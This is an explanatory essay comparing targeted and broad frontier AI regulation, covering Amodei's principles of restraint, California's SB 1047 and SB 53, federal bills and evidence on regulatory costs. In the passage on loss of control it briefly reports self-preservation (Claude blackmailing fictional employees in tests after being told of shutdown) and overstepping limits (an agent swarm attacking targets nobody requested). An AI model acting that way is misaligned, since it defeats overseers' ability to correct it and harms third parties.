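# Targeted versus broad regulation of frontier AI: collateral damage, simplicity and the least necessary burden

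## The case for restrained AI regulation and the challenge to it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the companies that build them. Many people who think these models could cause a catastrophe want governments to regulate them, but they disagree about how far the rules should reach. Targeted regulation covers only the actors, activities and risks that are the reason for regulating. Broad or sweeping regulation covers many actors, activities or risks, or forbids a whole line of development. "Sweeping" is usually a critic's word, but the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs used it to advertise a bill she is drafting with two colleagues, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

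Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives one of the plainest statements of the case for restraint in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the dangers of AI. The essay came out on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Near the start, Amodei makes three demands of government rules: they should try not to cause collateral damage, they should be simple, and they should "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done".

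He is not arguing for leaving the companies alone. He expects that some government action will be necessary, and he wants limited rules now. What he rejects is a slogan, "No action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake!", and his objection to it is practical: the attitude behind it, he thinks, simply produces backlash. He also leaves the door open. He sees "a decent chance" that much more significant action will eventually be warranted, and he sets two conditions for it. There must be stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January 2026, and people must understand the danger specifically enough to write rules that could address it. (He was asking for considerably more before the year was out.)

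### Three demands and four reasons

The three demands are easy to confuse. Avoiding collateral damage concerns people who are not the source of the risk, such as a small software firm that has to file safety reports for a harmless product. Simplicity concerns whether the people who must obey or enforce a rule can tell from its text what it requires. The least-burden demand concerns the rule's total burden, including the burden on companies that do create the risk, so under it even a reckless developer should not have to fill in forms that make nobody safer.

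A rule can meet one of these demands and fail another. A ban on training any model above a certain size would be simple but very burdensome. Exempting small companies spares bystanders but complicates the law, because somebody has to define "small" and decide how to treat a start-up with a rich parent company. A law that covered only the five largest developers could leave everyone else alone and still impose pointless work on those five. Amodei's own example of a rule that does well is the American restriction on exporting advanced chips, which he calls simple and mostly effective. In that note he does not weigh its cost to chipmakers.

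He gives four reasons for restraint. Government rules coerce companies that doubt the risks, and he concedes some chance that they are right. Rules can destroy economic value. Regulations often backfire or worsen the problem they address, and he thinks this is even more likely when a technology changes quickly. Finally, extreme demands provoke a political reaction against the whole cause.

The same evidence would not answer all of these arguments. Strong proof that the danger is real would do a lot to answer the worry about coercing sceptics. It would do much less to show that a particular rule works, since a government can be right about a threat and still write a useless law. The backlash argument depends on politics, and could count against a rule even if it was justified and effective.

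Amodei also has a stake in the answer. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommends taking Amodei's views seriously but with some scepticism, given how fast Anthropic's valuation is rising. It isn't clear whether that stake favours light or costly rules, since light rules save Anthropic money but costly ones can protect an established company from newcomers, a danger Frazier also raises. The state laws that Anthropic has supported bind Anthropic itself but exempt companies with under $500 million in annual revenue.

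### The 2024 version

Anthropic had been working towards this position for some time. In August 2024 California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill, and that October Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* set out what the company wanted instead. It names three elements of effective regulation: transparency about safety plans and test results, incentives for companies to make those plans good ones, and "simplicity and focus". The third element means that rules should be "as surgical as possible", carry no burdens "unnecessary or unrelated to the issues at hand", and be easy to understand and implement. In an early version of the backlash argument,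 Anthropic also feared that the public would come to associate the regulation needed to prevent disasters with "burdensome or illogical rules".

The 2024 statement urged speed as well as restraint, calling on governments to act within eighteen months and warning that the window for prevention was closing. Fifteen months later, the successes Amodei could point to were state transparency laws: California's SB 53, which Anthropic (2025) endorsed after reflecting on the failure of SB 1047, and New York's RAISE Act.

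In 2024 Anthropic hoped that regulation could make catastrophes much less likely at "a small and manageable cost" to the companies that had to comply, which assumes that an effective rule can be inexpensive. The phrase in the 2026 text, "the least burden necessary to get the job done", doesn't depend on that assumption and allows for a large burden if no inexpensive rule would work.

### Models, compute and weights

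A frontier model today is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The important feature for lawmakers is that it is general-purpose, so the same model can summarise a contract, write software or, in principle, help somebody plan an attack. Anthropic used this point in 2024 to argue against regulating AI use by use. It preferred rules about the underlying model and its safeguards, because a consumer product that can do almost anything has no single use to regulate.

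Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common approximation for a standard language model is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would take about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

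A compute threshold places legal duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Regulators like this measure because models tend to get predictably more capable as developers add compute, a regularity known as the scaling laws, and because big training runs are hard to hide. Anthropic put the cost of the necessary chips in the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, and concluded that the base model was "the easiest thing to track and regulate". However, compute measures the effort put into training, which is only a proxy for danger.

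A model's weights are its trained parameters. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. When a developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone can download them, run them privately and retrain them, including to remove safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back. In 2024 Anthropic said that regulation should follow measured risk and neither favour nor disfavour open weights as such. It accepted that the freedom to retrain a published model might be a separate risk, and that rules should give developers a reason to address it.

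### Which dangers are at issue

The argument over frontier regulation is mostly about three catastrophic risks. AI raises many other problems, from deepfakes to unemployment, but Anthropic's 2024 statement deliberately set aside nearer-term harms such as deepfakes and threats to child safety.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026, Amodei points to his company's model Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models can threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks.

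Another is biological weapons. The January essay argues that people with the skill to release a plague have seldom wanted to, since they tend to be highly trained and stable and to have much to lose. A model that coached an angry amateur through the work over weeks or months would break that link between skill and restraint. This argument is about what could happen, and it depends on a claim about would-be killers that is hard to test. Amodei himself notes that many known terrorists were fairly well educated. He answers that anyone who succeeds today must be capable, because the task demands it.

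Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably stop them. Amodei considers this a real risk, though he rejects the view that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. In January his evidence came largely from laboratory tests, in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees after being told that it was about to be shut down. By September there was a case outside such tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly.

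Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, could bring about all three dangers sooner. Amodei's later proposal therefore lists automated research and development as a fourth thing to test for.

### From disclosure to prohibition

Governments have several instruments for dealing with these risks, and they differ mainly in who decides whether a model is safe enough.

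A transparency law requires a developer to publish its safety plan and test results and to report serious incidents, but it lets the developer set its own safety standard. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. Anthropic recognized in 2024 that disclosure alone has a weakness, because a company could openly declare very weak practices.

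Under mandatory testing, an outsider measures what the model can do. The measurement only produces information, so much depends on what happens after a bad result. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs's office called sweeping, would have the government set standards that models must meet and would place government evaluators inside the companies.

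Licensing makes it illegal to release a model until an official approves it, so delay and indecision work against the developer. If the government only has the power to block releases, a company may release its model unless an official intervenes. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, takes the licensing approach.

Prohibition goes further, because no test result makes the forbidden activity lawful. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written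 safety rules, and after that would require federal approval, in effect a licence, for deployment.

### Where the camps divide

Amodei's January position has critics on both sides. Those who want little or no new regulation would rather rely on the companies themselves, an approach that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Basu was writing about an accord between President Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord was voluntary. The administration does not fit neatly into this camp, however, since Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

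Those who want binding standards think disclosure and promises have been tried and have not been enough. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and nineteen other organisations ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government (ARI, 2026). Others want a ban or a halt because they think some systems should not exist, or should not exist yet. Amodei (2026) still disagrees with them, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

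The principle of restraint doesn't specify how heavy regulation should be, so these camps don't fit neatly on a scale from light to heavy. The coalition behind the September letter describes its demands as "the minimum threshold" for a federal law, meaning the least protection it would accept. Amodei is talking about the least burden that achieves the goal, and one statute could satisfy both. Even a ban could pass Amodei's test if the danger were grave enough and every lighter measure failed. Someone who believes that survival is at stake also has no reason to want rules that hurt bystanders and prevent nothing.

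The disagreement must then be partly about the facts (how large the danger is, and which measures would reduce it) and partly about what to do before those facts are known. The question is when narrow, simple and light rules are enough to deal with the dangers of frontier AI, when only sweeping rules would be, and who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is incomplete.

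## What makes a regulation targeted or broad

Politicians use the word "targeted" for several different properties of a rule. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Two of their co-sponsors called it targeted in the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Scott Franklin meant that it covered a handful of companies and left start-ups alone. Scott Peters used the word for a bill with clear, uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Four months later, a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs advertised the SAFE AI Act as sweeping, and in it Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models.

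These uses are compatible because a rule can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Rules vary, mostly independently, in who must obey them, which activities they cover, which risks they address, how heavy a duty they impose and how long that duty lasts.

### The dimensions of scope

Lawmakers usually pick out frontier developers by the compute they use, the money they earn or the money they spend. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a "targeted transparency framework" and suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. A revenue test on its own can miss a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute's blog, points out this gap in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan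 released in June 2026.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, and its July text closed the gap. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to meet basic transparency and incident-reporting requirements, whatever their revenue. Heavier duties would begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The heaviest would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, which covers roughly five companies. Franklin's "handful" describes that top tier better than the whole bill.

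How targeted a rule is depends as much on the activity it covers as on whom it covers. A rule can apply when a developer trains a model, uses it internally or releases it, or when other people later use or modify it. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act's licensing would apply at release, while the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also test a model before its developer uses it internally. This is a big difference because the most capable models at any time tend to be unreleased.

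Some activities are also hard to describe in a statute. Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. Would it apply to a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or to an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results? Without a clear answer, a ban meant to stop one dangerous practice could also cover everyday software work at every AI company.

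Rules also differ in which harms they cover. California's SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that New York's law has the same single-incident limit and that the June federal draft left it out. Two hundred separate cyberattacks costing $10 million each would cause $2 billion in damage, but each would fall far below the state threshold.

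A single bill can define risk differently in different provisions. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has fairly broad reporting requirements. A developer would have to report a theft of model weights, a loss of control, or a model's deception of its own developer, even if nobody was harmed. The power to suspend a model is much narrower and would apply only where there was a catastrophic risk on roughly the scale used in California's law.

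People who agree on which companies to regulate can still disagree sharply about how much to require of them. Anthropic's 2025 proposal was for disclosure, and the company argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because methods for testing models go out of date within months. The September letter from ARI and its allies concerns much the same companies but asks for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The two sides disagree about whether outsiders can write a standard that stays useful, and whether developers will behave well enough without one.

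Duration also affects how targeted a regulation is, though it gets less attention. A suspension order under the July FRONTIER text would last 45 days provisionally and 90 days once final, and the Commerce Secretary could renew it only on a new finding of danger. The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures by 18 months, but its emergency power would take effect almost immediately.

A federal law can also have a wide effect by displacing other laws, even if it requires little itself. The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), Rep. Lori Trahan's office preferred to say that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though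 Roll Call noted that the draft itself drew no such distinction. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor under state protections into a ceiling.

The July bill narrowed the preemption to auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. It mostly left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. By December, none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

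### Seven measures compared

The table shows how the main frontier AI laws and bills stood on these dimensions in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act thresholds and penalties come from the July text, which Trahan has since revised.

| Measure | Who | Activity | Risks | Main duties and sanctions | Timing and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Training, internal use, release | Catastrophic, from a single incident | Publish and follow own safety framework; report incidents; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
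| RAISE Act (New York) | Close to California's definition | Training, internal use, release | Catastrophic, from a single incident | Similar framework; incident reports within 72 hours; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers of the largest models | Model development | Frontier safety | Published safety framework; incident reports | Passed May 2026, since enacted |
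| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers on the EU market; more duties for "systemic risk" models, with a presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | Development and sale of marketed models | Safety, fundamental rights, society as a whole; copyright | Documentation for most; testing and risk reduction for the largest; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
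| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers | Training, internal use, release | Catastrophic; wider for incident reports | Audits; suspension orders; up to $10 million per violation per day | Introduced July 2026, later revised |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Release | Dangers of advanced models | Government approval before release | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Internal use, release, pace of development | Public safety, infrastructure, national security | Government standards and evaluators; civil penalties; liability to third parties | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 |

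These measures cannot be ranked on a single scale from narrow to broad. The European rules cover the most developers and the widest range of harms. Even the provider of a fairly modest general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source providers are exempt from some of the paperwork. Yet a company can release a model in Europe without prior permission. The MONITOR Act would cover far fewer models but require a licence for each.

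The state laws resemble one another more closely. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, notes that SB 53 was the first American state law aimed specifically at advanced AI. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and to send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks of this kind.

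Amendments made New York's law much lighter without making it much narrower. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's, and those amendments removed the prohibition. The law still applies to the largest developers and their most powerful models.

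The burden of the federal bills also depends on their method of checking. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, whereas the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models. The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Although only developers would be liable, this provision could cover much of how other people use their models.

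### SB 1047, the hard case

California's SB 1047 shows that people can honestly disagree about whether a bill is targeted. When State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called it "sweeping". That early version covered some models because of their training compute and others because their capabilities were similar to those models'. Months of amendments had narrowed the bill by the time it reached Newsom that autumn.

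SB 1047 was narrow in which developers and risks it covered, as its supporters could point out. Until 2027, a new model would be covered only if its developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it and the compute had cost more than $100 million. That left out nearly every start-up and university. The bill's main safety duties also concerned only "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

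Opponents looked at what happened after a model's release. The bill extended a developer's duties to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned (trained further) on a limited budget. Suppose a large company published the weights of a covered model and a start-up spent $2 million fine-tuning them. The result would still be a derivative of the company's model, so the company would have had to take reasonable care, before release, that such versions would not cause or materially enable a critical harm. If the start-up had instead passed the bill's thresholds of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, for example by using 4 × 10²⁵ operations and spending $40 million, it would have created a covered model of its own and taken on the duties itself.

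Critics also objected to the bill's liability provisions. These would have let California's attorney general sue over a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Developers would have needed an annual outside audit and the ability to shut down the copies of a model under their control. The bill also covered companies that rented out large computing clusters, which would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

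The bill required developers to take reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law, and limited the shutdown duty to copies they controlled. Critics who said it made developers responsible for everything anyone did with their models were exaggerating. But nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable care for a model whose weights were already on thousands of computers. A cautious company might have decided not to publish its weights, which would have hurt researchers and small firms that relied on open weights, even though the bill placed no duty on them.

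In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, with sensitive data or for critical decisions. The bill, he wrote, would apply strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, summarises the veto as a judgement that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

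That summary combines two errors that need opposite corrections. If small models can be just as dangerous, the bill was under-inclusive (it missed harmful cases) and should have covered more developers. It was over-inclusive (it caught harmless cases) if large models often do harmless things, and the correction would be to cover fewer activities. A rule based on high-risk settings would follow particular uses more closely, but it would cover many hospitals, lenders and utilities that have never trained a model. It would also be poorly suited to the dangers SB 1047 addressed, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot at home, which is not usually considered a high-risk setting. Newsom's point about small specialised models was stronger, since a biology model could be dangerous even if it cost far less than $100 million.

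The size objection looks less decisive given that Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 also singles out developers by size, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserving its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in what it requires of them. It has no general duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harms, no mandatory outside audit, no shutdown requirement and no duty to safeguard against other people's modified versions. It penalizes failures such as not publishing a framework, not complying with it or not reporting an incident.

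The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider shift in state bills from liability towards transparency after the SB 1047 dispute. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says SB 53 starts with structured transparency so that the state can gather evidence for later regulation. A crude size test is easier to accept in a transparency law because, if it catches a harmless model, the developer only has to publish some documents, which is a much smaller burden than the risk of a lawsuit over someone else's modifications.

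### A definition, and why targeted does not mean weak

A regulation is targeted to the extent that the people it burdens, the activities it restricts and the risks it addresses are the ones that made it necessary. The burdens should include foreseeable indirect ones, and the rule should not outlast the danger. SB 1047 shows why this definition is better than counting the companies a law names or the activities it covers. A duty on five developers can change what thousands of other people are able to use. Counting activities is not enough either, because some modified models, such as a copy retrained to remove its safeguards, are part of the danger.

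Under this definition, SB 1047 was well targeted in the developers and harms it named. It was right to consider modified models, but its vague duty towards them would probably have burdened people who posed no unusual risk. Stating more clearly what a developer had to do before publishing weights could have reduced that problem without ignoring dangerous copies. The European Commission's guidelines instead use a compute threshold. As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and their duties then cover only the modification. This spares people who make small modifications, but it may leave nobody responsible when a small modification removes important safeguards.

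The definition deliberately leaves out how heavy the duty is. Lobbyists and legislators often use "targeted" to mean "light", and Anthropic's 2025 proposal was both, but a narrow law can be so weak that it is nearly useless. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), SB 53 doesn't require a company's safety commitments to be good enough, and a company can drop one by publishing a new policy. Anthropic had already conceded that disclosure rules have this weakness. The statute requires the developer to explain a material change within 30 days and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These provisions punish dishonesty, so an honest company with poor safeguards would face little risk of a penalty under them.

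A narrow rule can also be severe. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop the development, release or internal use of a single model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. The government would have to prove its case at an expedited hearing and lift the order once the risk had passed. The order would apply to only one model, but it would burden the company far more than anything in SB 53.

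The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The limit would apply directly to only a few companies, but it could stop a whole line of development for as long as it lasted, much as the proposed ban on superintelligence would do permanently. Whether such a limit counts as targeted depends on whether automated research is itself a source of the danger or can be made safe by controlling particular models, which can't be determined from the text of the bill.

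## Collateral damage: who is hurt without being the source of the risk

Collateral damage is harm that a rule causes to people or activities that are not the source of the risk it addresses. This is narrower than the cost of regulation. Suppose a law makes the five largest developers pay for an outside audit before each release. The fee is an intended burden, since it falls on the companies whose models might be dangerous. If the law also makes them file a form that nobody reads, that is a wasteful compliance cost, but it falls on the same companies. The law causes collateral damage if a small software firm loses the model its product runs on because an audit is late, or if a university has to audit a harmless model because the law defines "developer" too loosely.

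A rule can also fail by leaving attackers as well equipped as before. This is a different fault from collateral damage, but one rule can have both. For example, it could take a model away from security teams while criminals switch to another.

Here, "collateral damage" includes both intended and unintended harm, although in military use the phrase suggests an accident. A customer who loses a tool is just as badly off if the official who signed the order foresaw the loss.

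Regulation can harm bystanders in several ways. A badly drawn rule may bind them directly. A regulated company may pass its costs on through prices, contract terms or the loss of a product. Fear of a rule may deter people it doesn't bind, and a delay at one developer may hold up everyone waiting for its next model.

### How rules for a few developers reach other people

Very few start-ups train models using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the American frontier laws begin to apply. Most rent a model from a large developer, or download one, and build a product on it. A frontier rule therefore affects them mainly through their supplier, who may charge more, release models later or write new reporting duties into the contract. Investors may also pay less for a start-up whose growth plan would eventually bring it under the rule.

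Academic researchers depend on the same suppliers, because almost no university can afford a frontier training run. Researchers also lose out if a rule makes companies wary of publishing weights, as SB 1047 might have done. Access rules can shut out safety researchers along with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes American limits on foreign access for also keeping out other countries' AI safety institutes.

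Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, raises the problem that some duties assume control that publishers of open-weight models have given up. For a company with a closed model, a duty to cut off a dangerous user is an ordinary operating cost. A company that has published its weights cannot comply, so for it the same duty amounts to a ban on publishing.

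Whether the publisher of an open model is a bystander depends on the model. The publisher of a small translation model is one. But Kahn (2026) wrote in July, in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, that an open model able to turn software flaws into working attacks on its own was probably only months away. Users could remove that model's safeguards, so its publisher would be a source of risk, and a burden on that publisher would not be collateral damage.

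Ordinary users can lose access to parts of a model as well as to the whole. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes small AI systems, called classifiers, that watch each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for its Fable 5 model than in any earlier launch. No statute required that, but a statute with heavy penalties for misuse would push every developer toward a larger margin.

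If better models speed up the search for treatments, holding back a model also delays some treatments for patients. Kahn describes Claude Science, an Anthropic product for laboratory research. According to Anthropic, early users report substantial gains in work that includes drug discovery.

However, holding back a model delays research by less than the length of the hold. Suppose a discovery project needs 24 months with today's model and 18 with the next one. If a regulator holds the new model back for two months, the researchers do a twelfth of the work with the old one and then need another 16.5 months. They finish after 18.5 months, two weeks later than they would have without the hold. Drugs already in clinical trials are delayed little or not at all. A permanent halt would delay this project by the full six months, and later projects would also lose whatever later models could have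 added.

Some measured evidence comes from medicine itself. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) studied the 1962 American law that made drug companies prove their products worked. The number of new chemical entities reaching the market fell from about 41 a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, and Peltzman attributed the decline to the law. The decline had begun before 1962, so he probably attributed too much of it to the law. The comparison with AI is also loose, because drug regulators license treatments, while a frontier AI regulator would license one of the tools researchers use to look for them.

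### What Europe's data protection law did to small firms

The American frontier AI laws are too new to provide much evidence about their effects on bystanders. Opponents of AI rules often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, instead. It took effect in May 2018, and economists have studied its effect on small technology firms in some detail.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to GDPR, and they found that launches of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that GDPR reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the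 long run.

The exits are weaker evidence of harm, because losing an app that hardly anyone used does little damage. The missing launches matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, and halving the number of attempts also removes some future successes. But nearly every app in the store could have had European users, so the study had no clean comparison group and its result depends heavily on timing. Google also began requiring new apps to target a recent version of Android in August 2018, which may explain some of the missing launches. The estimate also does not include the value of the privacy that people gained.

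In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States, before and after GDPR took effect. In the first version of the paper, weekly EU deals fell by 17.6 percent relative to American ones, and the money raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent.

Measuring Europe's fall relative to America can exaggerate the damage. If each has 100 deals and five move from Europe to America, Europe ends up about 10 percent behind, although the total number of deals hasn't changed. The study also covered only the first few months after the law took effect, when uncertainty about enforcement was highest.

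Later research has qualified these results without overturning them. Jia, Jin and Wagman later found that the drop was larger where the investor and the venture were in different countries. Garrett Johnson (2022) reviewed the wider literature in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* and found economic harms, but stressed how hard it is to find firms that the GDPR left untouched. In *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2024) used survey data from German firms and found a shift from radically new products towards incremental ones, a less severe loss than a general collapse of innovation.

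Very little of this applies directly to a law about a handful of AI companies. The GDPR binds almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including a two-person app studio that would have nothing to file under SB 53. The investment result is more relevant, because investors react to rules they expect as well as to rules that already bind a company. If distant investors stayed away because the law was unfamiliar, a clear exemption might remove much of the problem, but we can't tell from the GDPR studies.

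### The disputed price of the EU AI Act

Most of the published dispute over cost estimates for the EU AI Act is about its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than its rules for frontier models. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system conformed. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value.

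Mueller (2021) reached a far larger total in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF. He estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. A business with a turnover of €10 million could face costs of up to €400,000 for a single high-risk system. He equated this with 40 percent of the business's profits, which assumes a profit of €1 million.

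Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021) responded to Mueller in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. They worked at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the Commission's supporting study, so they were defending their interpretation of their own numbers. Mueller had relied on their figure of 17 percent for the extra cost of compliance. They said it applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that did none of the required work already. If a tenth of AI systems were high-risk and cost as much as the others, a 17 percent surcharge on them would add 1.7 percent to total spending on AI. Much of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system, which many firms selling regulated products already have.

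The CEPS reply is convincing about the total, but it doesn't lower the cost for a small firm that does start from nothing. All of these figures concern the 2021 draft, before lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models, so they cannot show what those duties cost a frontier developer, let alone its customers.

The dispute does show that any estimate for a frontier law should be checked for its assumptions about how many harmless systems the law covers and how much of the required work companies would do anyway. A law like SB 53 should place little burden on bystanders, because it covers very few models and several of the largest developers had published safety frameworks before California required them.

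### Exempting small companies

The usual remedy for collateral damage is an exemption. Amodei says Anthropic tried to limit such damage in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and cites the exemption of smaller companies "unlikely to produce frontier models" as an example. In California, a company below the $500 million revenue threshold that trains a frontier model still has basic reporting duties, but it doesn't have to write and publish a full safety framework.

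Revenue is used because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a safety framework and the staff to maintain it cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but half for one that takes in $10 million.

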